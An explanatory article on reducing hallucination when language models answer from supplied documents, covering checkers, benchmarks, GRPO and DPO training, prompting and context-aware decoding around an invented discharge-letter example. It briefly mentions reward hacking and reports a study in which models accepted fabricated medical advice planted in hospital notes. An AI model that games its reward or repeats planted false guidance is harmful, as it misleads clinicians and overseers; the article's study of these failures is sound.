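# Reducing hallucination when language models answer from supplied documents: exact quotation, stated uncertainty and step-level rewards

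## What it means for an answer to stay within its documents

Source-grounded question answering means answering a question from documents supplied with it. A large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, receives the question and the documents and writes a reply. Sometimes a user supplies the documents, such as a contract or a patient's file. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that dates from 2020, a search step picks passages out of a larger collection and the model answers from them. RAG lets a model answer from private or recent material that was not in its training data, and it gives the reader something to check the answer against.

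A model given documents can still write statements that the documents do not support. In this setting, hallucination means such content. Each such statement is an unsupported claim, and researchers measure hallucination by counting these claims. For example, a medical or legal answer may contain four supported claims and one invented number, and the number may be the part that matters.

### An invented example

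The following discharge letter is invented, and it serves as the running example for every method described later.

> Apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Aspirin stopped. Check kidney function in two weeks.

Apixaban is a drug that prevents blood clots. The next doctor to see the patient asks a model what dose of apixaban the patient takes and what the last kidney result was. The letter gives the dose but no kidney result, so a correct answer would be, "5 mg twice daily. There is no kidney result in the letter, only an instruction to check in two weeks." The second sentence of that answer is an abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the documents do not contain the answer.

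A model can fail on this letter in four ways.

| Failure | Example of a bad answer | What is in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The patient takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily." | 5 mg twice daily |
| Added detail | "The patient takes 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation." | The dose, with no reason for it |
| Filled gap | "The last creatinine was 88 µmol/L." | No result |
| Misattached quotation | "Kidney function was normal at discharge: 'Check kidney function in two weeks.'" | The quoted words, which report no result |

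All four answers look plausible. Apixaban comes in a 2.5 mg dose, which doctors prescribe for some older or lighter patients and some with weak kidneys. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is a common reason to prescribe the drug, so the added detail may well be true of this patient, but the doctor can't tell from the answer that it came from outside the letter. Creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function and 88 is an ordinary value for an adult, so a doctor who believes the number might put off the test. A simple program that compares quotations with the letter would accept the misattached one, because it checks only whether those exact words appear there.

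### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not they are true, and factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the documents contain. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define a test for each in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer fails the faithfulness test if the reference text lacks sufficient evidence for even one claim. It fails the factual test only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date, name or number is untrue. A claim can therefore be unsupported without being contradicted. The 2.5 mg answer fails both tests. The atrial fibrillation answer fails the faithfulness test but passes the factual one if the patient does have atrial fibrillation.

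Valjakka and colleagues worked with general-knowledge questions, where penalising a true addition is a mistake. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summarisation. In the discharge letter example, the doctor asked about this patient and cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one. Many papers instead use "intrinsic" for errors that contradict the source and "extrinsic" for additions to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that these schemes only partly overlap. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

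The factual test above also treats the reference as correct, but a supplied document may be wrong. If the discharge letter mistakenly lists 5 mg for a patient who takes 2.5 mg, the answer "5 mg twice daily" is faithful to the letter but false.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a large experiment in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the fabrications across all the material, including almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts.

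"Cold milk" is the right answer to "What does the note advise?" but a dangerous answer to "What should the patient do?" Methods that raise faithfulness do not correct false documents and could make this problem worse, since they push the model to rely on the document over what it learned in training. Attribution helps somewhat, because "The discharge note recommends cold milk" remains true even when the recommendation is bad, and the reader can still doubt the note.

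### Why models go beyond the text

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored from training, as opposed to what it reads in the supplied documents. It includes the usual doses of apixaban, the usual reasons for prescribing it and the usual range of creatinine values. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) summarises research in which models often ignored the supplied text when it conflicted with this stored knowledge.

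How often a model follows a document that contradicts its memory seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. When the models saw only the sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When each model had already answered from memory in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and DeepSeek V3 followed the sentence only 53% of the time. In that second set-up, Claude followed the sentence on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects but 71.7% of those about famous ones. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it essentially 100% of the time on a subset of 100 questions.

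Older experiments seemed to disagree. In one, models kept their trained answer 47% of the time; in another, they followed the document 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how the experimenters built their false documents. Swapping one name in a passage leaves the rest inconsistent with the new name, while a passage written around the false answer contains no such clue.

These results are encouraging about contradiction, at least for short texts. We can learn little from them about gaps, because every document in the experiment contained an answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested gaps directly. Roig generated documents from a database, and so knew exactly what was missing, then asked models about people or things that appeared nowhere and about fields that a particular document left out. The missing kidney result is an example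 of the second kind. Among 35 open-weight models (those with published trained weights), the best invented an answer to 1.19% of such questions when the documents ran to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other strong models invented answers to 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take that much text invented answers to more than 10%.

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports an earlier round of tests with the same method, in which DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of questions about single documents at 128,000 tokens but invented answers to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist. Stronger models have since appeared, so the percentages are dated, but a system that passes a test made only of answerable questions may still invent answers when its documents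 contain none.

Models also miss passages that are in the documents. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports tests of Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions whose answer lay in one sentence of a longer text. All three did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy dropped to 80.4%. A model that overlooks the line with the apixaban dose may supply a dose from parametric knowledge, just as it might if the line were missing.

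Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a model used a passage or already knew the answer. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates the two by asking the same questions under four conditions: with no documents, with the full documents, with passages from a search step, and with only the passages that contain the evidence. The measure is

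share recovered = (score with the documents − score with none) / (score with the evidence alone − score with none)

Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full documents and 0.90 with the evidence alone. The first scores 0.10 without documents, so it has gained 0.50 of a possible 0.80, or 63%. The second scores 0.50 without documents, so it has gained only 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or 25%, and could have produced most of its right answers from memory. In synthetic tests, Xia found that open-weight models benefited less from evidence inside a long input than from the same evidence alone. On more realistic questions that required combining several passages, though, models scored higher with the full documents than with the output of the search step. Shortening the input in RAG is therefore risky too, because the search can drop a necessary passage before it reaches the model.

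Training also pushes models towards answering, because when only right answers earn credit, a model can earn it by guessing but not by admitting that it lacks the answer.

### How training changes what a model writes

Some remedies change the model's instructions or check its output, while others retrain the model. Post-training follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

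In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. For the discharge letter, an example would pair the letter and question with the correct answer, including any abstention. Because the method uses only good answers, it includes no example of an invented creatinine value marked as bad.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human preferences, from a fixed rule, or from a checker, which is a model or program that judges whether a passage supports a statement.

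Unlimited pursuit of reward would damage the model, so developers usually add a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The aim of training becomes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer, the deduction is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, so an answer that training has made ten times as likely loses 2.3β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without a penalty the model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also limits reward hacking, in which the score rises without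 the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same penalised aim without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. It needs pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. Write *g* for the logarithm of an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO then minimises

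loss = −log σ( β × [*g*(chosen) − *g*(rejected)] )

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update. What the model learns depends on the pairs. "There is no kidney result in the letter" against "the last creatinine was 88" teaches it about gaps, while "5 mg" against "2.5 mg" teaches it about contradiction.

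Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one question. The model writes a group of answers, each receives a reward, and the training signal for an answer is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss and also limits how much one update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability.

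Suppose the model writes eight answers about the discharge letter. An answer earns 1 if it states the dose and reports that the result is missing, and 0 otherwise. If one answer in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If none succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains. A model that never admits a gap therefore cannot learn to do so from this reward alone. It needs some examples first, and supervised fine-tuning is the obvious way to provide them.

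Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by three in the group with one success and by two in the evenly split group, so questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong gain weight relative to those it gets right about half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this bias and a second one, which comes from how GRPO averages over tokens. GRPO divides a wrong answer's penalty among its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less than it should be. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the length effect. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) reports that another variant, DAPO, drops the KL penalty, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) adds that DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. Two systems described as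 using GRPO may therefore differ in ways that affect their results.

In the basic method, every token of an answer shares the same advantage. An answer with the right dose and an invented creatinine value scores 0 in the example above, so training makes the correct dose less likely along with the invented value. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version that scores each reasoning step and gives every token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. On mathematics problems, this version outperformed the one that scores only the whole answer.

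## Measuring how much of an answer is unsupported

Researchers need to decide which statements in an answer the documents support, both to reward faithful answers and to show that a method makes answers more faithful. They usually split the answer into claims, find the passage relevant to each claim, judge whether the passage supports it, and combine the judgements into a score, which depends on the choices made at each step.

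### From an answer to an error rate

Suppose a model answers the doctor's question with "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation, and the last creatinine was 88 µmol/L." A second model, told to list the separate facts, might return four claims: the patient takes apixaban, the dose is 5 mg twice daily, the reason is atrial fibrillation, and the last creatinine was 88 µmol/L. The letter supports two of the four, so the error rate is 50%. If the second model also separates the dose from its frequency, giving five claims, the rate drops to 40%. If the evaluator treats the whole sentence as one claim, the rate is 100%.

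Each claim must also make sense on its own. A checker given only "It was 88" cannot verify it, so some systems first rewrite the claim as "The last creatinine was 88 µmol/L."

The next step is to compare each claim with the documents. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give a sense of the work involved. Biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts, and comparing each fact with five documents took 130 to 205 checks. In their set-up a checker M returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not, and one supporting document is enough:

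support for c = the largest value of M(D, c) over all documents D

This rule is simple but has two weaknesses. A claim such as "kidney function has worsened since discharge" may need one number from the letter and another from a later blood test, so neither document supports it alone. Tang, Laban and Durrett suggest joining the documents in such cases, though they did not need to in their own data. The rule also ignores disagreement between documents. If an old letter lists a dose of 2.5 mg and a new one lists 5 mg, either dose counts as supported.

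The evaluator can then report the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. These numbers can be far apart. If 2% of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in an answer of ten claims is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. For an answer of 30 claims it is 45%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the share of affected answers lower than this.

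### Who judges, and how accurately

Human labels are the usual standard, but trained people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators with biomedical training to rate whether article abstracts supported 100 claims, on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. The annotators then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. Their first judgements matched that consensus on only 54, 57 and 69 of the 100 claims. With the scale reduced to contradiction, neutral and agreement, the matches rose to 73, 75 and 78.

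Human labelling is also too slow to cover every answer, so researchers train small models to do it. These models decide whether one text follows from another, a task called entailment. AlignScore, a 2023 model that scores how well a claim aligns with a text, was the leading specialised checker before MiniCheck. Tang, Laban and Durrett argued that such checkers overlooked individual facts inside a claim and had trouble combining information from several sentences, so they built MiniCheck's training data to correct this.

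For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when read together. For example, "The dose was halved" follows from "She took 5 mg in March" and "She now takes 2.5 mg," but not from either alone. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another missing one of them. The two documents look almost the same, but only the complete one supports the claim. A second procedure created similar pairs by removing sentences from real documents.

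Tang, Laban and Durrett trained MiniCheck, a checker with 770 million parameters, on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. They found that it matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost and beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points, without first splitting sentences into separate facts. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that MiniCheck scored 81.4 on average across six human-labelled datasets, ranging from 72.9 to 91.0.

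The comparison with GPT-4 used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of documents and human-labelled claims that now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Newer checkers have overtaken both models. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list nimble-v4-max as the best single model in November 2026, with a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. GauntletScore, a product of the company where they work, combines three models and scored 79.51%, a statistical tie with nimble-v4-max. The leading systems all score around 90% on one of the datasets, REVEAL, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts.

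An average also hides which kind of mistake a checker makes. Two of the models inside GauntletScore accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. The third, a general-purpose frontier model, was stricter. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with using the strict model alone, this rule raised the share of supported claims accepted by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the share of unsupported claims caught by 2.0. Someone checking a medical record might well prefer the strict model, despite its extra false alarms, because it misses fewer unsupported claims.

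Reviewers can at least spend less time on claims where the checkers agree. When the first two models both classified a claim as supported with high confidence, which happened for 20% of claims, they were right 98.7% of the time.

Med-V1 uses small models to check biomedical citations. Jin and colleagues trained two versions, each with three billion parameters, on 1.5 million synthetic examples. On 14,274 pairs of claims and articles, they were 72.8% and 73.2% accurate. Much larger models, including GPT-5, ranged from 71.7% to 73.6%, and the base models for Med-V1 scored about 51%.

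These figures probably understate how good the checkers are. When annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors, they found 139 in which its verdict was defensible or the claim itself was faulty. In one case, a claim named four treatments for post-traumatic stress but the article covered only two, and Med-V1 answered "partial agreement" where the label was "neutral." *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own checker disagreed with the labels on 36 of 200 claims from another common dataset, and some of those disagreements may be labelling errors too. A lead of one or two points on such tests is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

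A model's accuracy on a test also differs from the share of its warnings that are correct in use. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines, each with a single citation, and the model marked about 5% as contradicted by the cited article. Annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. The other 68 were wrong or unconfirmed, but the confirmed ones mattered and would have been hard to find by checking all 57,000 citations by hand. For example, one guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit.

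Large general-purpose models need no special training to judge whether a document supports an answer. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of reasoning about long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human labels on about 91% of factual-consistency judgements, at a cost of 1.6 to 3.2 cents per question. The human annotators' majority agreement rate was 92%, so this test can show little further improvement. Giving the judge examples also helps. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a model judge that is given human-labelled hallucinations as examples and agrees with people better than earlier automatic methods.

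Judges may be least accurate on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same held for the discharge letter, a judge would make more mistakes about the dose than about a side remark. The study measured factuality against web sources, though, and the pattern may differ when the documents are supplied.

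### Marking the exact words

Span detectors mark the unsupported words in an answer, so readers can see which words to distrust instead of getting only a verdict on the whole answer. Researchers usually test them on RAGTruth, which pairs source documents with model-written summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. Human annotators marked every unsupported stretch of the model-written text.

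The score, span F1, combines precision (the share of marked characters that are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported characters that the detector marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In "The patient takes 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation," the unsupported part is "for atrial fibrillation," which is 23 characters long. A detector that marks "twice daily for atrial fibrillation" marks 35 characters, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 66%. Its F1 is only 0.79, even though it found the error. A span F1 in the 0.50s therefore does not necessarily mean that a detector missed half of all errors.

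Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained a detector called RL4HS with GRPO, using span F1 as the reward. The detector reasons about the answer before it lists the unsupported spans. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 58.3 on RAGTruth, compared with 55.4 for the same base model with supervised fine-tuning, 51.2 for OpenAI's o3 and 42.2 for GPT-5. On question answering alone, the gain over supervised fine-tuning was small (54.8 against 53.9). GPT-5 found more of the unsupported text than RL4HS (71% against 56%), but only 30% of what it marked was unsupported. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

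Training with ordinary GRPO made the detector more likely to mark nothing. It received full reward for returning an empty list when an answer contained no unsupported text, but otherwise it had to locate the exact words, and small mistakes greatly reduced the reward. Su and colleagues therefore halved the advantage for answers with no unsupported text. They did this after GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because that division would have cancelled out a smaller reward. In the seven-billion-parameter version, average recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2% and F1 from 54.2 to 55.9.

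### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Because every checker makes mistakes, the share of claims it flags is not the share that are unsupported. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction works here too. It needs the checker's sensitivity, which is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of supported claims it leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of unsupported claims, then

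share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of claims as unsupported. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 claims, about 67 are unsupported, and the checker flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 supported claims, so nearly half of its flags are wrong despite its 95% specificity.

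The estimate depends heavily on specificity, falling to 4.1% if specificity is 93% and rising to 9.1% if it is 97%. To measure a specificity of 95% to within about three points, someone must label roughly 200 supported claims by hand.

The correction can give an impossible result. If one of the two models with 89% specificity and 67% sensitivity flagged 10% of claims, the formula would give a rate of −1.8%. A checker with that specificity should wrongly flag about 11% of claims even if every claim is supported, so its specificity on these documents must be higher than it was on the test. Figures from a public benchmark therefore don't transfer safely, and anyone who wants a corrected rate should label a sample of answers from the system they are evaluating.

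### What FaithEval and FACTS Grounding measure

RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact test checkers, using text that someone has already labelled. FaithEval and FACTS Grounding test the models that write the answers.

FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark from Salesforce researchers, pairs questions with passages that lack the answer, contradict one another, or support a false answer. The third type, called counterfactual, uses multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. A language model writes a passage supporting a wrong option, and the tested model scores a point for choosing that option. A model that gives the true answer from what it learned in training gets no point, so the counterfactual score measures only faithfulness to the passage.

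FACTS Grounding tests models on longer answers. Google DeepMind (2024) built it from 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), human raters wrote the tasks, which include question answering, summarising and rewriting, and avoided any that needed expert knowledge or mathematics. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from fields such as medicine, law and finance.

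Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in the current version, score each answer, and a single ungrounded claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. The judges also reject answers that avoid the request. For example, if the question is why revenue fell, they reject "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't explain why revenue fell. The final score is the average over the two judges.

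Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers with human ratings. GPT-5 agreed with the raters 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76%. Because the raters had found about 79% of the answers grounded, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often than either model did. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight, which avoids rewarding a judge for approving everything.

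Their figures imply that GPT-5 caught about 68% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 27% of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 49% and wrongly rejected 17%. At these false-alarm rates, the judges would give a model whose answers were all grounded a score of only about 78%. The sample is small and the rates may differ between models, but a FACTS score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the answers contain fabrications.

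### Current scores

When FACTS Grounding launched in December 2024, the leading model scored 83.6%, but that figure is out of date because the benchmark now uses different judges. Under the new judges, Cheng and colleagues reported 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko. Developers have since released several newer generations of models.

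Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and hallucination detection, publishes a leaderboard with more recent figures. The company asks models to summarise articles using only the text supplied. Its checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, excluding refusals.

On the old version of this test, Vectara listed hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1% for the leading models in August 2025. Vectara replaced the test because it no longer separated the models, though people still cite such rates as evidence that hallucination has nearly disappeared. The new test has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals. At its launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the newer and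 generally stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

Hobbs and Hinson report that, as of October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon was at 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was at 5.6%. General progress in AI has not steadily improved results on this test.

Even when 12% of summaries contain an unsupported claim, such claims can be rare. If each summary contained ten claims and errors were independent, about 1.3% of claims would be unsupported. HHEM's mistakes also affect the published rates, so the real difference between two models can be smaller or larger than the published one.

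Models also rank differently on the two tests. GPT-4.1 has a lower error rate than the newest models on Vectara's summaries, but it scored 45.6% on FACTS Grounding in December 2025, well below GPT-5. Vectara limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, while FACTS Grounding requires long answers and rejects evasive ones. Someone choosing a model to answer detailed questions about contracts would learn more from FACTS Grounding, and even more from testing models on their own contracts.

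### Reading an error rate with coverage and content

A model can lower its error rate by answering less often. On Vectara's old leaderboard, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but answered only 89.5% of the time, while the models ranked near it almost always answered. Vectara calculates the rate only from completed summaries, so a model that refused every difficult article would appear more accurate. Vectara therefore also publishes the answer rate, a form of coverage, and the average summary length.

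Evaluators cannot detect vague answers from coverage alone. "The patient takes medication" is a faithful reply to the question about apixaban, and a system that wrote only such sentences would have full coverage and no unsupported claims. Evaluators also have to count the supported claims.

Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 medical questions, told them to cite articles in various formats, and used Med-V1 to check each claim against its citation. The error rates were high because the models answered from memory, without supplied documents. In the standard citation styles, the cited article failed to support the claim 43% to 56% of the time for GPT-4o and 45% to 53% for GPT-5. Although these rates are similar, GPT-5 made far more claims per answer across all formats (19 to 36, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o). It gave 2.6 to 8.3 supported claims per answer, compared with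 0.2 to 3.2 from GPT-4o, but also many more unsupported ones.

The invented figures below show how far the measures can diverge when two systems each receive 100 questions.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered | 50 | 95 |
| Claims per answer | 2 | 10 |
| Share of claims unsupported | 2% | 4% |
| Supported claims in total | 98 | 912 |
| Unsupported claims in total | 2 | 38 |
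| Chance of an unsupported claim in an answer, if errors are independent | 4% | 34% |

System A has half the error rate per claim, but System B provides nine times as much supported information. System A is safer for a nurse who will act on each answer without checking it. A lawyer who will verify every statement against the file anyway may save more time with System B, if its 38 errors are easy to find.

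## Reducing fabrication without retraining the model

The easiest way to reduce unsupported claims is to change the prompt. A builder who runs an open-weight model can also change how it chooses each word, and anyone can check the finished answer and delete or rewrite any claims that fail the check. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so a builder can try one, measure its effect and undo it.

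### Instructions in the prompt

A grounding prompt tells the model to use only the supplied documents. For the discharge letter, it might read, "Answer only from the letter. Say where each statement comes from. If the letter does not contain something, say so." The first sentence discourages additions such as atrial fibrillation. The second helps the doctor see which statements to look up. The last gives the model an acceptable answer about the missing kidney result.

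Telling the model to use only the document can work very well against contradictions. With that instruction, the five models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a false one-sentence document essentially every time. Smaller models given whole passages improved much less in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026), which tested six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the true answer in each passage with a false one, the models scored 56.9 out of 100 for agreement with the passage when told simply to answer from it, and 60.3 when told to follow it even against their own knowledge. On the counterfactual questions in FaithEval, the stronger instruction raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 64.8%.

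Neither experiment tested attribution by itself. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which prompts that treated the passage as someone's opinion made models more faithful to it. Asking "What dose does the letter give?" instead of "What dose does the patient take?" is a similar change and is easy to try. A stricter version is to require exact quotations, which a program can check.

Permission to say "I don't know" has a more visible drawback. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. One prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The other added a "don't make it up" instruction telling the model to admit when the text did not contain the answer. The texts filled between a tenth and all of each model's maximum input length.

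| Model | Questions without fabrication, before → after | Stated facts found, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% |

The instruction helped GPT-5 mini a lot and DeepSeek V3.2 somewhat, but made almost no difference to the other two models. All four date from 2025, and all except DeepSeek are the small, fast versions in their families. GPT-5 mini also graded the answers. The exact figures may therefore not carry over, but the variation between models probably does, so a builder has to test the wording on the model they plan to use.

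GPT-5 mini fabricated less with the instruction, but it also declined to report facts that were in the text. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, and its documents don't answer 100 of them. If the fabrication questions in this experiment are representative of those 100, the instruction would prevent about 16 fabrications and lose about 55 correct answers among the other 900. The trade was worse when the text filled the model's whole input. In that case, the share of questions without fabrication rose from 73% to 90%, but the share of facts found fell from 89% to 72%, so the same 1,000 questions would yield 17 fewer fabrications and 153 fewer correct answers. That may still be acceptable for the discharge letter, because a doctor who reads "the letter does not give the dose" can look for it, but would have no such warning that a creatinine value was invented.

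A prompt that discourages refusals can add fabrications. The medical system in *MAM-AI* (2026) answers questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers changed the prompt because the model was deflecting too many questions. With Google's Gemma 4, failures due to refusal fell from 27 to 7, but failures due to unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. An unhelpful refusal is often the safer mistake in medicine, so this was a bad tradeoff if the additions concerned treatment. Developers who change a prompt to reduce refusals should count unsupported claims before and after the change.

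### Comparing predictions with and without the documents

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In context-aware decoding, a method that Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, the model computes these scores twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once with only the question. The second set shows what the model would write from parametric knowledge. The method then calculates

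adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the documents − *a* × score without them

where *a* sets the strength of the correction. When *a* is 0, the model writes as usual.

Suppose the model is about to write the apixaban dose and is choosing between 5 mg, which is in the letter, and 2.5 mg. With the letter, the scores are 2.0 for 5 mg and 1.8 for 2.5 mg. Without it, they are 0.5 and 2.0, because in this example the model has a strong prior expectation of the lower dose. If these are the only two options, the ordinary probability of the right dose is 55%. With *a* = 0.5, the adjusted scores are

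5 mg: 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75

2.5 mg: 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.70

and the probability of the right dose rises to 74%. With *a* = 1 it rises to 87%.

Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for passages that contradicted what the model had learned. On NQ-Swap, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B, which was not trained to follow instructions. For FLAN-T5 XXL, which was, the share rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. The large early gains therefore came partly from models that were very bad at using a passage, and a current model has less room to improve.

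The correction can also damage an answer that was already right. Suppose the model expects 5 mg even without the letter, and is now choosing between "5 mg" and "not stated." The score for "5 mg" is 3.0 with or without the letter. The score for "not stated" is 2.0 with the letter but −1.0 without it, because that answer makes little sense when there is no document. Without the correction, the probability of "5 mg" is 73%. With *a* = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 3.0 for "5 mg" and 3.5 for "not stated," so the probability of the right dose falls to 38%. This happens because the method favours answers whose scores the document raises, and the letter didn't raise the score of "5 mg."

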